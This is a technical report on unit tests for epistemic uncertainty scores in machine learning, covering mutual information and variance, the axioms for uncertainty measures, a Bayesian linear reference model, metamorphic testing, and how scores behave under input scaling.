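# Unit tests for epistemic uncertainty estimates: what an uncertainty score should satisfy and how to check it

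## Epistemic uncertainty scores and what a unit test of one checks

An epistemic uncertainty score is a number that a machine-learning method assigns to an input to express how wrong the model's prediction could be because the model has not learned enough. Engineers use these scores to decide when a model should abstain, when a person should take over and which new examples are worth labelling. A unit test of a score is a pass-or-fail check of one stated property, in a case where the tester knows the right behaviour beforehand. The name comes from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests for single functions. Researchers need these tests because ordinary datasets do not record the correct score for an input.

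Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about a prediction that comes from what the model has not learned. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true data-generating process. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a flipped coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put the chances at one half in both cases, but looking the word up in a dictionary would resolve only the second question, so uncertainty about the word is epistemic and uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also call epistemic uncertainty the reducible part of the total, a definition that other researchers dispute.

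### Second-order distributions and the two usual scores

A classifier that outputs a single probability for each class gives one half in both situations. Methods that distinguish them use a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible predicted probabilities. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) uses a set-up in which a two-class model returns, for each input, a distribution Q over θ, the probability of the positive class. If Q is concentrated near θ = 0.5, the model has learned that the two classes are equally likely. If Q spreads over the whole range from 0 to 1, the model has learned almost nothing about the input, although the average of Q may still be 0.5. Many methods supply only a few draws from Q, such as the outputs of several separately trained networks.

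The mutual information score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For M predictions p₁, …, p_M with average p̄ it is

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), with H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

The entropy H is largest when a distribution gives every class the same probability. It is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm, so a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. H(p̄) measures the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions measures the aleatoric part, which is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which prediction was right.

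Suppose an ensemble of two models faces a two-class problem, and one member gives the positive class a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, with entropy 0.693. Each member has entropy −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325, so the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both members instead give 0.5, the user sees the same average prediction, with the same entropy, but each member's entropy is also 0.693, so the score is 0.

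The other usual score is the predictive variance: the variance, across the draws, of the predicted mean. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, obtain it from the law of total variance. Writing w for the weights of the model,

Var(y) = Var_w(E[y | w]) + E_w(Var[y | w]).

The term Var_w(E[y | w]) is the score, and the remaining term is the average noise. For a label coded as 0 or 1, the predicted mean is the predicted probability, so the score is 0.4² = 0.16 for the disagreeing ensemble and 0 for the agreeing one.

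Both scores can be read as expected error. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the regret, the excess error of a predictor over the best predictor that knows the true label probabilities. For a Bayesian model, averaging the regret over the posterior gives the mutual information under logarithmic loss and the variance under squared loss. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) gives a single formula for both scores, E[G(θ)] − G(E[θ]), where G is a convex function and the averages are taken over Q. Setting G to negative entropy gives the mutual information, and setting it to the squared length of the probability vector gives the variances summed over the classes. For a strictly proper loss, the difference is zero only when Q puts all its probability on a single point.

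Mutual information and variance are related but not interchangeable. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) approximates mutual information by dividing the variance of each class probability by twice its mean and summing over the classes. For members at 0.6 and 0.4, this gives 0.0200 nats against an exact 0.0201. For members at 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.32 against 0.368, so the approximation becomes less accurate as disagreement grows. Dividing by the mean also makes the same variance count for more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Members at 0.45 and 0.55 have the same variance as members at 0.01 and 0.11, 0.0025, but the first pair has mutual information of 0.005 and the second 0.026. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that Bayesian models often use mutual information and ensembles often use variance, and that such measures are not directly comparable across models. A test that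 expects a particular number therefore has to specify which score it checks.

### How estimators produce a score

In this report, an estimator is the whole procedure that produces a score: the model, its training and the final formula. Most of the estimators tested in later sections belong to one of five families.

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task, typically networks with different random starting weights. Each member's output counts as one draw from Q, so either formula applies. Because training each member takes compute, ensembles usually have between five and ten members. Wimmer and colleagues warn that such a small sample misses the low-probability regions of Q, which particularly harms the epistemic estimate.

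Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units in a network during training. The user leaves it on at prediction time and runs the same input through the network many times. For regression, *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023) computes the epistemic variance as the mean of the squared outputs minus the square of the mean output, and the aleatoric part as the average of the predicted noise variances. The procedure directly measures how sensitive the output is to missing units. The blog survey *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* finds the theory behind this unconvincing but says the method works well enough in experiments for people to keep using it.

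A Gaussian process is a probability model over functions. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function values at inputs x and x′. For regression with Gaussian noise, the epistemic variance at an input x is exactly k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k, where the matrix K holds the kernel values among the training inputs, the vector k holds those between x and the training inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. Classification has no such closed form and needs approximations.

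Evidential networks output the parameters of a second-order distribution in a single pass, so the score comes from a formula instead of repeated predictions. For classification, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) gives a closely related construction for regression, in which the epistemic variance equals the expected noise variance divided by κ, one of the network's outputs. κ behaves like a count of observations, but the network predicts it rather than counting data, so tests need to check whether it tracks the evidence near an input.

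Feature-distance methods compare the network's internal representation of a new input with its representations of the training data and report a distance or a density. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues say these single-pass methods are appealing because they add almost no computation to a prediction, but question whether they are well calibrated. Unlike a spread of predictions, a distance between representations has no natural unit, so a tester can check whether it rises or falls but not whether it equals a specific value such as 0.368.

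### Why no held-out label gives the right score

Practitioners normally check a model on held-out examples, whose labels it did not see in training. This works for predictions but not for epistemic scores, as the two small ensembles show. Both have an averaged prediction of 0.5, so both incur a logarithmic loss of ln 2 at that input, whichever label is observed and however many are collected. Comparing labels with averaged predictions therefore cannot distinguish a score of 0.368 from a score of 0. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, has the same limitation because it uses the same averaged predictions.

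Collecting many labels for the same input helps only partly. With enough of them, a researcher can estimate the true label probabilities and, from these, the regret, which Paplhám and colleagues point out cannot be computed from data with a single label per input. But the regret of one trained model is a single realised error, while the score is an expectation over the errors the model might have made. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the ensemble's members predict 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is exactly right, so the ensemble has zero regret. Its score of 0.368 may still be right, because the members had not learned the answer and their errors happened to cancel. In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2021) add the practical difficulty that someone must decide how many people to ask, and which ones, if disagreement among people is to serve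 as the truth.

The correct score depends on what can be inferred from the training data under stated assumptions, and a real-world label does not provide that information. Unit tests therefore use selected cases rather than arbitrary inputs. The tester either builds a case simple enough that the correct score can be calculated, or makes a change whose effect on the score can be derived by argument and compares the scores before and after.

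### The reference model

The worked examples in later sections use one such simple case, a Bayesian linear regression with two weights. An input is a pair of numbers (a, b), and its label is

y = w₁a + w₂b + ε,

where the noise ε is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Before any data arrive, the weights w₁ and w₂ have independent standard normal distributions. The training set consists of n labels, all taken at the input (1, 0).

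Every training label has the form y = w₁ + ε. The weight w₂ meets a zero each time and never enters the data, so its distribution after training is what it was before, with variance 1. For w₁, Bayes' rule adds the log of the prior to the log of the likelihood:

−½w₁² − ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₁)² = −½(1 + n)w₁² + w₁ Σᵢ yᵢ + constant.

This is the log of a normal density with mean Σyᵢ/(1 + n) and variance 1/(1 + n). The weights remain independent, since no term contains both. The mean prediction at (a, b) is w₁a + w₂b, and its variance is therefore

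v(a, b) = a²/(1 + n) + b².

With n = 9, the variance is 0.1 at (1, 0), where all the data lie, and 1 at (0, 1), a direction with no data. The Gaussian process formula gives the same result when the kernel is the dot product aa′ + bb′ of two inputs (a, b) and (a′, b′).

v is the epistemic term in the variance decomposition of Depeweg and colleagues, and the noise variance of 1 is the aleatoric term. A new label at (1, 0) thus has a total variance of 1.1, and one at (0, 1) a total variance of 2. The mutual information between the label and the weights is ½ ln(1 + v), which comes to 0.048 nats at (1, 0) and 0.347 at (0, 1). It rises whenever v rises, so in this model, unlike in the classification examples above, the two scores always put inputs in the same order.

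These values are exact given the prior, but the prior affects some of them much more than others. If each weight had a prior variance of 4 instead of 1, the score at (0, 1) would rise from 1 to 4, while the score at (1, 0) would rise only from 0.1 to 1/(0.25 + 9), or 0.108. Reasonable estimators should agree on the score where data are plentiful. Where there are no data, the score depends only on the prior, so an estimator that starts from other assumptions can give a value other than 1 even if its code and reasoning are correct.

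### Exact values, invariances and directions

One kind of test, the exact-value test, compares a score with a known number. In the reference model, the tester fits the estimator to nine labels at (1, 0), reads off the variance score at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and compares the results with 0.1 and 1. This catches small mistakes in the code. Code that returns the total variance gives 1.1 and 2. Code that returns the standard deviation gives 0.316 and 1, which passes at (0, 1) but fails at (1, 0), a good reason to check more than one input. The pass margin has to allow for sampling error. If an estimator draws M predictions from the correct posterior, the variance it computes has a relative standard error of about √(2/(M − 1)), which is 14% with a hundred draws and 71% with five. An exact-value test of a five-member ensemble is therefore sensible only if the tester averages over many repetitions.

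An invariance test checks that the score stays the same after a change that should not affect it. Adding ninety more labels at (1, 0) should not change the score at (0, 1), because those labels carry no information about w₂. Reversing the signs of both input coordinates should not change the score either, because it only negates the mean prediction.

A direction test checks whether the score rises or falls, but not by how much. Adding the same ninety labels should lower the score at (1, 0), which falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the exact calculation. Moving the input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) should raise the score, from 0.1 to 1.1 when n is 9. Because the test only compares the order of two scores, it also works for a feature-distance score with arbitrary units.

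Useless scores can pass some of these tests. A score that equals 7 everywhere passes every invariance test. A score of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of labels, ignores the input. It passes the exact-value test at (1, 0) and correctly falls there when labels arrive, but it fails the invariance test at (0, 1) because it falls there too.

Invariance and direction tests closely resemble metamorphic testing, a technique for checking programs whose correct output is hard to determine. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem, an oracle being whatever decides if an output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the technique in *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 report reposted in 2020. *METTLE* (2018) uses the sine function as an example. Few people know the sine of an arbitrary angle offhand, but any correct program must return the same result for x and π − x. Such a rule is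 called a metamorphic relation, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines as a necessary property of the correct function, stated over two or more inputs and their outputs. A violation shows that the program has a fault even when nobody knows which output is wrong, but outputs that satisfy the relation may still both be wrong.

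Some relations are one-sided rather than equalities. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, give the example of a shop's search page, where restricting a search to one region should return a subset of the original results. A direction test on a score is one-sided in the same way. Relations can also involve changes to the training data. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), many relations for learning systems transform the training data or the test data, and the output should then either stay the same or change in a specified way.

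*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which applies the same three kinds of test to language models' predictions instead of uncertainty scores. A commercial sentiment classifier misclassified 76.4% of simple negation sentences with known answers. Its prediction changed in 20.8% of cases when the testers swapped place names, which should make no difference, and became more positive in 34.6% of cases when they added a negative phrase. These last two tests, of invariance and direction, needed no labels.

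It is harder to establish that a property is necessary for an uncertainty score than for a sentiment classifier. Anyone who reads a sentence can see that a place name should not affect its sentiment. In the reference model, it is a theorem that an uncertainty score must rise or fall after some change, but for a neural network trained on photographs, this requirement rests on assumptions about what the network could have learned. A failed test may therefore be evidence against those assumptions as well as against the estimator.

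### Where the tests come from

There is no standard suite of unit tests for epistemic uncertainty. The checks come from separate papers, which state them in different forms and for different purposes. Wimmer and colleagues propose axioms for the formula that turns a second-order distribution into a number, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* checks its own measure against five of them. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives three expected properties from the ways earlier papers had evaluated their methods. One is that the score should be higher where the risk of a wrong prediction is higher. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) write their checks as research questions, such as whether uncertainty falls on average as training data are added and rises away from most of the data. They test six algorithms against these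 questions, using synthetic data from a known formula.

Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, complain of a fragmented vocabulary and incoherent assessment tools, and call for standards. One obstacle is that papers use the term "epistemic uncertainty" for different quantities. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find density-based, information-based and variance-based ones in the literature. The definition of one quantity may require a behaviour that the definition of another does not, so a check copied from one paper to another can fail a score for lacking a property its definition does not require.

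## Checking the formula on hand-made distributions

The easiest unit test of an uncertainty score needs no trained network. The tester writes a second-order distribution by hand, gives it to the formula and compares the output with a value or an ordering worked out in advance. For an ensemble of two models that predict two classes, the input is a table with one row of class probabilities per model, such as (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Because no trained model is involved, a surprising result points to a problem with the formula, its code or the tester's expectation.

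### The axioms

Most of these expectations come from a list of axioms by Wimmer and colleagues, which Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, restated more precisely and extended. Five of the axioms constrain the epistemic score of a second-order distribution Q:

- The score is never negative.
- The score is zero when Q puts all its probability on a single prediction. Sale and colleagues add that it is zero in no other case.
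- The score is highest when Q is uniform over all possible predictions.
- The score rises under a mean-preserving spread, which widens Q without moving its average. Formally, the spread adds to each candidate prediction a random amount whose expected value is zero, whatever the candidate was. A weak version of the axiom only forbids the score to fall.
- The score stays the same under a shift that moves every candidate prediction by the same amount.

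Under a sixth axiom, aleatoric and total uncertainty should both rise when Q keeps its spread and moves towards equal class probabilities. Sale and colleagues add two more. Aleatoric uncertainty should be zero if every candidate in Q is certain of one class. If the tester splits the classes into two groups, the uncertainty over all the classes should not exceed the sum of the two groups' uncertainties.

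### Results for two classes

The table gives the two usual scores for six distributions over θ, the probability of the positive class. An atom is a single value of θ that has nonzero probability, so two atoms with equal probability correspond to an ensemble of two models.

| Distribution of θ | Mutual information (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One atom at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal atoms at 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
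| Equal atoms at 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.193 | 0.083 |
| Equal atoms at 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.160 |
| Equal atoms at 0 and 1 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

Mutual information fails the shift test. Moving the atoms from 0.5 ± 0.1 to 0.85 ± 0.1 doubles it, although the spread doesn't change, because the same variance produces more mutual information near 0 or 1. Wimmer and colleagues demonstrate the failure with uniform distributions on the intervals from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85. They report 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the second value should be 0.043. Mutual information still breaks the axiom in their example, but it rises by about a tenth rather than doubling.

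It also fails the maximum test, since the uniform distribution scores 0.193 and the atoms at 0 and 1 score 0.693. A uniform Q is a common Bayesian prior, and Wimmer and colleagues would expect the uncertainty to be epistemic before any data arrive. The entropy decomposition instead assigns 0.5 of the total 0.693 nats to noise.

The variance score is 0.01 for both shifted pairs, so it passes the shift test. It fails the maximum test because it is 0.083 for the uniform distribution and 0.25 for the atoms at 0 and 1. Sale and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the variance summed over the classes satisfies every epistemic axiom in the list except the maximum. With two classes, this sum is twice the value in the table.

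The same cases catch coding errors. Atoms at 0 and 1 make the program evaluate 0 ln 0, which should count as 0 but usually comes out as "not a number" in floating-point code. Variance code that divides by M − 1 instead of M returns 0.02 instead of 0.01 for the atoms at 0.4 and 0.6. Code that uses base-2 logarithms returns 1 instead of 0.693 for the atoms at 0 and 1. The non-negativity test needs a small tolerance, because rounding can turn an exact zero into a tiny negative number.

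### The spread axiom and its conflict with the maximum

Published papers disagree on whether mutual information passes the spread test. Wimmer and colleagues say it does not, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* repeats the claim. But Sale and colleagues say that entropy-based scores summed class by class satisfy the strict spread axiom. With two classes, that sum is twice the mutual information, so the two claims cannot both be right.

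Mutual information passes the spread test, and the proof is short. It equals E[G(θ)] − G(E[θ]), where G is negative entropy. A mean-preserving spread leaves E[θ] unchanged, so the second term stays the same. The first term rises by Jensen's inequality, because G is strictly convex and the spread adds variation. Wimmer and colleagues offer a counterexample that moves from equal atoms at 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform distribution, but the mean falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so this is not a mean-preserving spread. Mutual information also rises in this example, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats. Failing the spread test therefore points to a bug in the tester's code.

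The strict spread axiom also rules out the maximum axiom. Suppose θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and we replace each value of θ by 1 with probability θ and by 0 otherwise. The expected replacement is θ, so this is a mean-preserving spread, and it produces equal atoms at 0 and 1. Any score that satisfies the strict spread axiom must therefore be higher for these atoms than for the uniform distribution, so the uniform distribution cannot have the highest score.

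*Not Just How Much, But Where* states that no single measure satisfies all five axioms. This is true of the strict version, but under the weak version a measure can satisfy all five by giving the same score to the uniform distribution as to the atoms at 0 and 1. For example, a measure that returns 0 when Q is a single atom and 1 otherwise passes all five tests, but it cannot distinguish an ensemble with members at 0.49 and 0.51 from one with members at 0 and 1.

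### Ignorance and disagreement

Wimmer and colleagues regard the failed tests as defects in mutual information. They argue that a learner whose Q has equal atoms at 0 and 1 has ruled out every value in between, so it knows more than a learner with a uniform Q and should have lower epistemic uncertainty. They accept that mutual information is calculated correctly, but conclude that it measures divergence or conflict among the candidate predictions rather than ignorance.

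The opposing case rests on reading mutual information as expected excess error under logarithmic loss. The best single prediction is 0.5 for both learners. If the truth is either 0 or 1, that prediction is far off whichever it is, whereas under the uniform distribution many of the candidate values lie close to 0.5, where the excess loss is small. On this view, someone who wants to know how wrong the prediction could be should worry more about the learner whose distribution is split between 0 and 1. The failed shift test has a similar explanation. Predicting 0.5 when the truth is 0.6 gives an excess loss of 0.020 nats, while predicting 0.85 when the truth is 0.95 gives 0.051 nats.

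Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, keep the shift axiom. They say they depart from Wimmer and colleagues by placing the epistemic maximum at equal atoms on the predictions that give one class probability 1. They reason that if the uncertainty is purely epistemic, every remaining candidate is one of these predictions, and the ambiguity is greatest when they are equally likely. Their score is the smallest average distance from Q's candidates to any single prediction. With two classes, this is the mean absolute deviation from the median, which is 0.1 for both shifted pairs, 0.25 for the uniform distribution and 0.5 for equal atoms at 0 and 1.

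This distance score passes only the weak spread test. For a distribution with equal probability at 0.4 and 0.6, moving half of the probability at 0.6 to 0.55 and the other half to 0.65 raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.01125 but leaves the mean absolute deviation at 0.1.

The 2024 paper by Sale and colleagues restores the requirement that uncertainty be highest for a uniform Q, but calls it "not without controversy", particularly in statistics and decision theory. Wimmer and colleagues themselves question it, because a uniform Q could describe either a learner that knows nothing about θ or one that has established that all values of θ are equally probable, so it may represent ignorance poorly.

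The differential entropy of Q, −∫ q(θ) ln q(θ) dθ, measures ignorance directly but breaks other axioms. It is highest for the uniform distribution and does not change under a shift, but it is negative for every other distribution on the same range. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.4 has a differential entropy of ln 0.4, or −0.916. For the atoms of a finite ensemble, it is minus infinity, however far apart they are.

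The choice of tests depends on what the score is supposed to mean. If it expresses how wrong a prediction could be, non-negativity, zero at certainty and the spread axiom are reasonable requirements. The shift axiom suits squared error, where the expected excess error is the variance, but not logarithmic loss. The uniform maximum suits a measure of ignorance, but it is incompatible with the strict spread axiom.

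### Per-class decomposition

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) splits its approximation of mutual information into one term per class to show which classes the uncertainty comes from. Each term is the variance of the class's probability divided by twice its mean. The sum of the terms satisfies non-negativity, zero at certainty and the spread axiom. It fails the shift test, giving 0.020 and 0.039 for the two shifted pairs, and the maximum test, giving 0.167 for the uniform distribution and 0.5 for atoms at 0 and 1.

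The paper defends dividing the variance by the mean as a way to keep rare classes visible. A probability with mean μ cannot have a variance above μ(1 − μ), so if the average prediction for a class is 0.01, its variance stays below 0.01 however strongly the members disagree. Dividing by the mean removes this ceiling, but it also makes the score depend on location, which violates the shift axiom.

An experiment on retinal photographs supports the argument. The model graded diabetic eye disease, and its average probability for the most severe grade was only about 0.06. The researchers deferred the most uncertain images and measured the share of the remaining serious cases that the model had classified as safe. With 80% of the images kept, this share was 30.2% when they ranked images by the largest per-class term among the serious grades, 33.9% with mutual information and 40.9% with the summed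 variance of the serious grades.

The division makes the approximation inaccurate when the disagreement is lopsided. Suppose nine members of an ensemble give a class a probability of 0 and the tenth gives it 0.5. The exact contribution of that class to the mutual information is 0.115 nats, but the approximation gives 0.225. Adding the next term of the series brings it to −0.375, which fails the non-negativity test. The researchers therefore left this term out of the score, but they use its relative size as a warning that the approximation is unreliable. The sum also overestimates the mutual information when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, it was 1.17 times the mutual information for one Bayesian network and 1.89 times for Monte Carlo dropout.

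### Variance-gated ensembles

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, adjust the members' predictions before applying the entropy formula. For each class, they compute the mean p̄ and standard deviation s across the members, then use them to calculate a weight, 1 − exp(−p̄/(ks)), where k sets the strength of the adjustment. They multiply every member's probability for the class by this weight and rescale each member's probabilities to sum to 1, which reduces the influence of classes on which the members disagree.

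The resulting epistemic score is never negative and is zero when the members agree. It reaches its maximum when each member is certain of a different class, and Gillis and colleagues argue that it rises when the members move further from their average while the average stays the same. The drawback is that total uncertainty can fall as disagreement grows, because the weights suppress the classes the members disagree on. In one example from Gillis and colleagues, with k = 2, three identical members become different while keeping the same average, and the total falls from 0.730 to 0.592.

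Gillis and colleagues say that both their score and ordinary mutual information pass the shift test, but their own example contradicts this. They move three members from an average of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to an average of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) without changing the standard deviations. Mutual information rises from 0.016 to 0.045, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The weighting reduces this gap from 0.029 to 0.006 when k is 2.

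Contrary to their argument, a large enough k does not necessarily make the gap as small as one likes, because for large k the weights become proportional to p̄/s, which still differs between classes. In the example, the two scores approach about 0.009 and 0.006, so the shift then lowers the score instead of raising it.

The paper also gives a faster score, 1 − γp̄₁, that uses only the two leading classes. Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the highest and second-highest average probabilities, and γ is 1 − exp(−(p̄₁ − p̄₂)/(s₁ + s₂)). If every member gives two classes 0.5 each, the margin p̄₁ − p̄₂ is zero and the score is 1, its highest value, even though the members agree perfectly. The score fails the test of zero at certainty because it measures doubt about the decision, whether from noise or missing knowledge.

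### A correct formula with a wrong ensemble

All of these tests take Q as given, so they cannot detect a Q that misrepresents what the model has learned. For example, suppose a faulty estimator for the reference model fixes the weight w₂ at 0 in every ensemble member. Every member then predicts 0 at the input (0, 1), and the variance formula correctly returns 0 for those predictions, but the exact posterior variance there is 1.

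For trained networks, the uncertainty scores depend strongly on the source of Q. Wimmer and colleagues applied the same entropy formulas to two estimators trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then presented shapes closer and closer to a square. With a ten-member ensemble, the change was mainly in aleatoric uncertainty, roughly as they expected. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network and draws new weights from it, most of the measured uncertainty was epistemic.

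The retinal experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* gave a similar result. The paper summarises each score by the area under the curve of missed serious cases, where lower is safer. With a network trained to output a distribution over its weights, the largest per-class term did best, at 0.285, while a score that rises when probability shifts between safe and serious grades from one member to another had 0.416. With Monte Carlo dropout, the per-class term rose to 0.419 and the other score fell to 0.197, the lowest of all. The formulas were the same in both runs, so the reversal came from the predictions.

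## Checking the response to input size and distance from the training data

Even a correct formula can receive the wrong predictions, so the remaining tests check the whole estimator. One of the quickest tests changes only the input and needs no retraining. The tester multiplies an input by growing factors, moves it past the edge of the training data, or places it in a gap between two clusters, and then plots the score against the size of the change. In many papers, the score is expected to rise in all these cases. That expectation is correct only for some models, so the tester has to work out how the score should respond for the model being tested.

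### Input scaling in the reference model

In the reference model, the variance score is v(a, b) = a²/(1 + n) + b². Multiplying both coordinates by k multiplies every draw of the prediction w₁a + w₂b by k, and so multiplies the variance by k². With n = 9, doubling the input raises the score from 0.1 at (1, 0) to 0.4 at (2, 0), and from 1 at (0, 1) to 4 at (0, 2). If the tester plots the score against k for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 on log-log axes, the points should lie on a line with a slope of 2.

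Code that returns the standard deviation gives a slope of 1. Code that returns the total variance rises only from 1.1 to 1.4 when the input moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The mutual information rises from 0.347 to 0.805 nats between (0, 1) and (0, 2), a factor of 2.3, so the factor of four applies only to the variance score. If the model has an intercept, its constant input stays at 1 when the other coordinates double, so the ratio approaches four only for large inputs.

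Two useless scores pass the test. A score of 0 everywhere passes because four times 0 is still 0, so the test must also require a positive score. The squared length of the input, a² + b², passes without using the training data. It equals 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so checking that the score differs between those two inputs rules it out.

### Ensembles of overparametrised linear models

A linear model is overparametrised when it has more weights than training examples, so that many weight vectors fit the data exactly. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) derives the variance of an ensemble of such models. Each member predicts xᵀw for input x and weights w. Its starting weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance α², and it is trained by following the gradient of the squared error until it fits noiseless labels exactly.

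Let the matrix X hold the training inputs as rows and the vector y hold their labels. The gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can change w only in directions that those inputs span. In these directions every member reaches the same solution, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. In all other directions the weights keep their starting values. If P is the matrix that removes from a vector the part that the training inputs span, a member that started at w₀ ends at

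w = Pw₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The last term is the same for every member, so the variance comes from the first term alone:

Var(xᵀw) = xᵀP(α²I)Px = α²‖Px‖².

The score is therefore α² times the squared length of the part of the input that the training data do not span. Young compared this formula with simulated ensembles of 256 members, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, for values of α that differed by a factor of up to about 300. Over ten repeats, the median relative error was 1.9%, which sampling error alone could explain. A variance computed from 256 draws has a relative standard error of 8.9%, and averaging ten repeats reduces it to 2.8%. The median size of a normal error is about two-thirds of its standard error, or about 1.9% here.

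If the true weights have a normal prior with variance τ², the exact posterior variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's score is proportional to this variance but off by a factor of (α/τ)². The two match if the starting distribution is the prior, since α then equals τ, but engineers usually choose the starting scale to make training work well, not to express a belief about the task.

The same argument applies to the reference model, although its labels are noisy and it has only two weights. All the training inputs lie at (1, 0), so every member ends with w₁ equal to the average label and w₂ at its starting value. The ensemble variance is α²b². With α = 0.1, the variance is 0.01 at (0, 1), where the exact answer is 1. At (0, 2) it is 0.04, so the ensemble passes the doubling test with a score that is a hundred times too small. At (1, 0) the variance is 0 instead of 0.1, so the ensemble also correctly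 ranks (0, 1) above (1, 0). Setting α to 1 corrects the score at (0, 1) but not at (1, 0), because all the members fit the same noisy labels and so have the same w₁.

The scaling test should therefore be run alongside an exact-value test. When no exact value is available, the tester can retrain the ensemble with a different starting scale. In this example, changing α from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the score at (0, 1) by a hundred, although the data and task stay the same.

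### Why classifiers respond differently

A two-class classifier usually computes a logit z, which can be any real number, and converts it into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probability approaches 0 or 1 as the logit grows in magnitude, so two classifiers' probabilities can get closer together even as their logits move further apart. The table shows this for two ensembles, each made of two linear classifiers without intercepts, whose logits grow in proportion to the input.

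| Input multiplied by | Variance of the logits | Mutual information, logits 1 and 3 at the start | Mutual information, logits −1 and 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.016 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00002 | 0.693 |

In the first ensemble, the members start with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.953. Tripling the input raises these to 0.953 and 0.9999 and reduces the mutual information by two-thirds. In the second ensemble the members favour different classes, so scaling up the input pushes their probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the mutual information approaches its maximum of ln 2. The variance of the logits is the same in both ensembles and grows with the square of the scaling factor, as in regression.

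An exact Bayesian classifier would also fail a doubling test on the mutual information. Suppose the posterior distribution of the logit at some input is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Multiplying the input by k changes these to km and ks. For large k, almost every draw gives a probability close to 0 or 1, and the share close to 1 is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mutual information then approaches the entropy of that share. If m is twice s, the share is 0.977 and the limit is 0.109 nats, far below the maximum.

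For classifiers, then, the tester should apply the scaling test to the logits. *JUCAL* (2026) proposes a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers. It similarly hypothesizes that requirements written for regression suit the diversity of an ensemble's logits quite well, but should not apply directly to a classifier's epistemic uncertainty.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

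Saturation also affects deep networks. A ReLU network is built from units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up nearly any input makes such a classifier almost certain of one class.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As an input x is scaled up, it moves away from the origin in a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each class's logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical linear functions in that region, one class almost always has the fastest-growing logit, and its probability tends to 1. Temperature scaling, a common correction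 that divides all logits by a constant, only increases the distance at which the probability gets close to 1.

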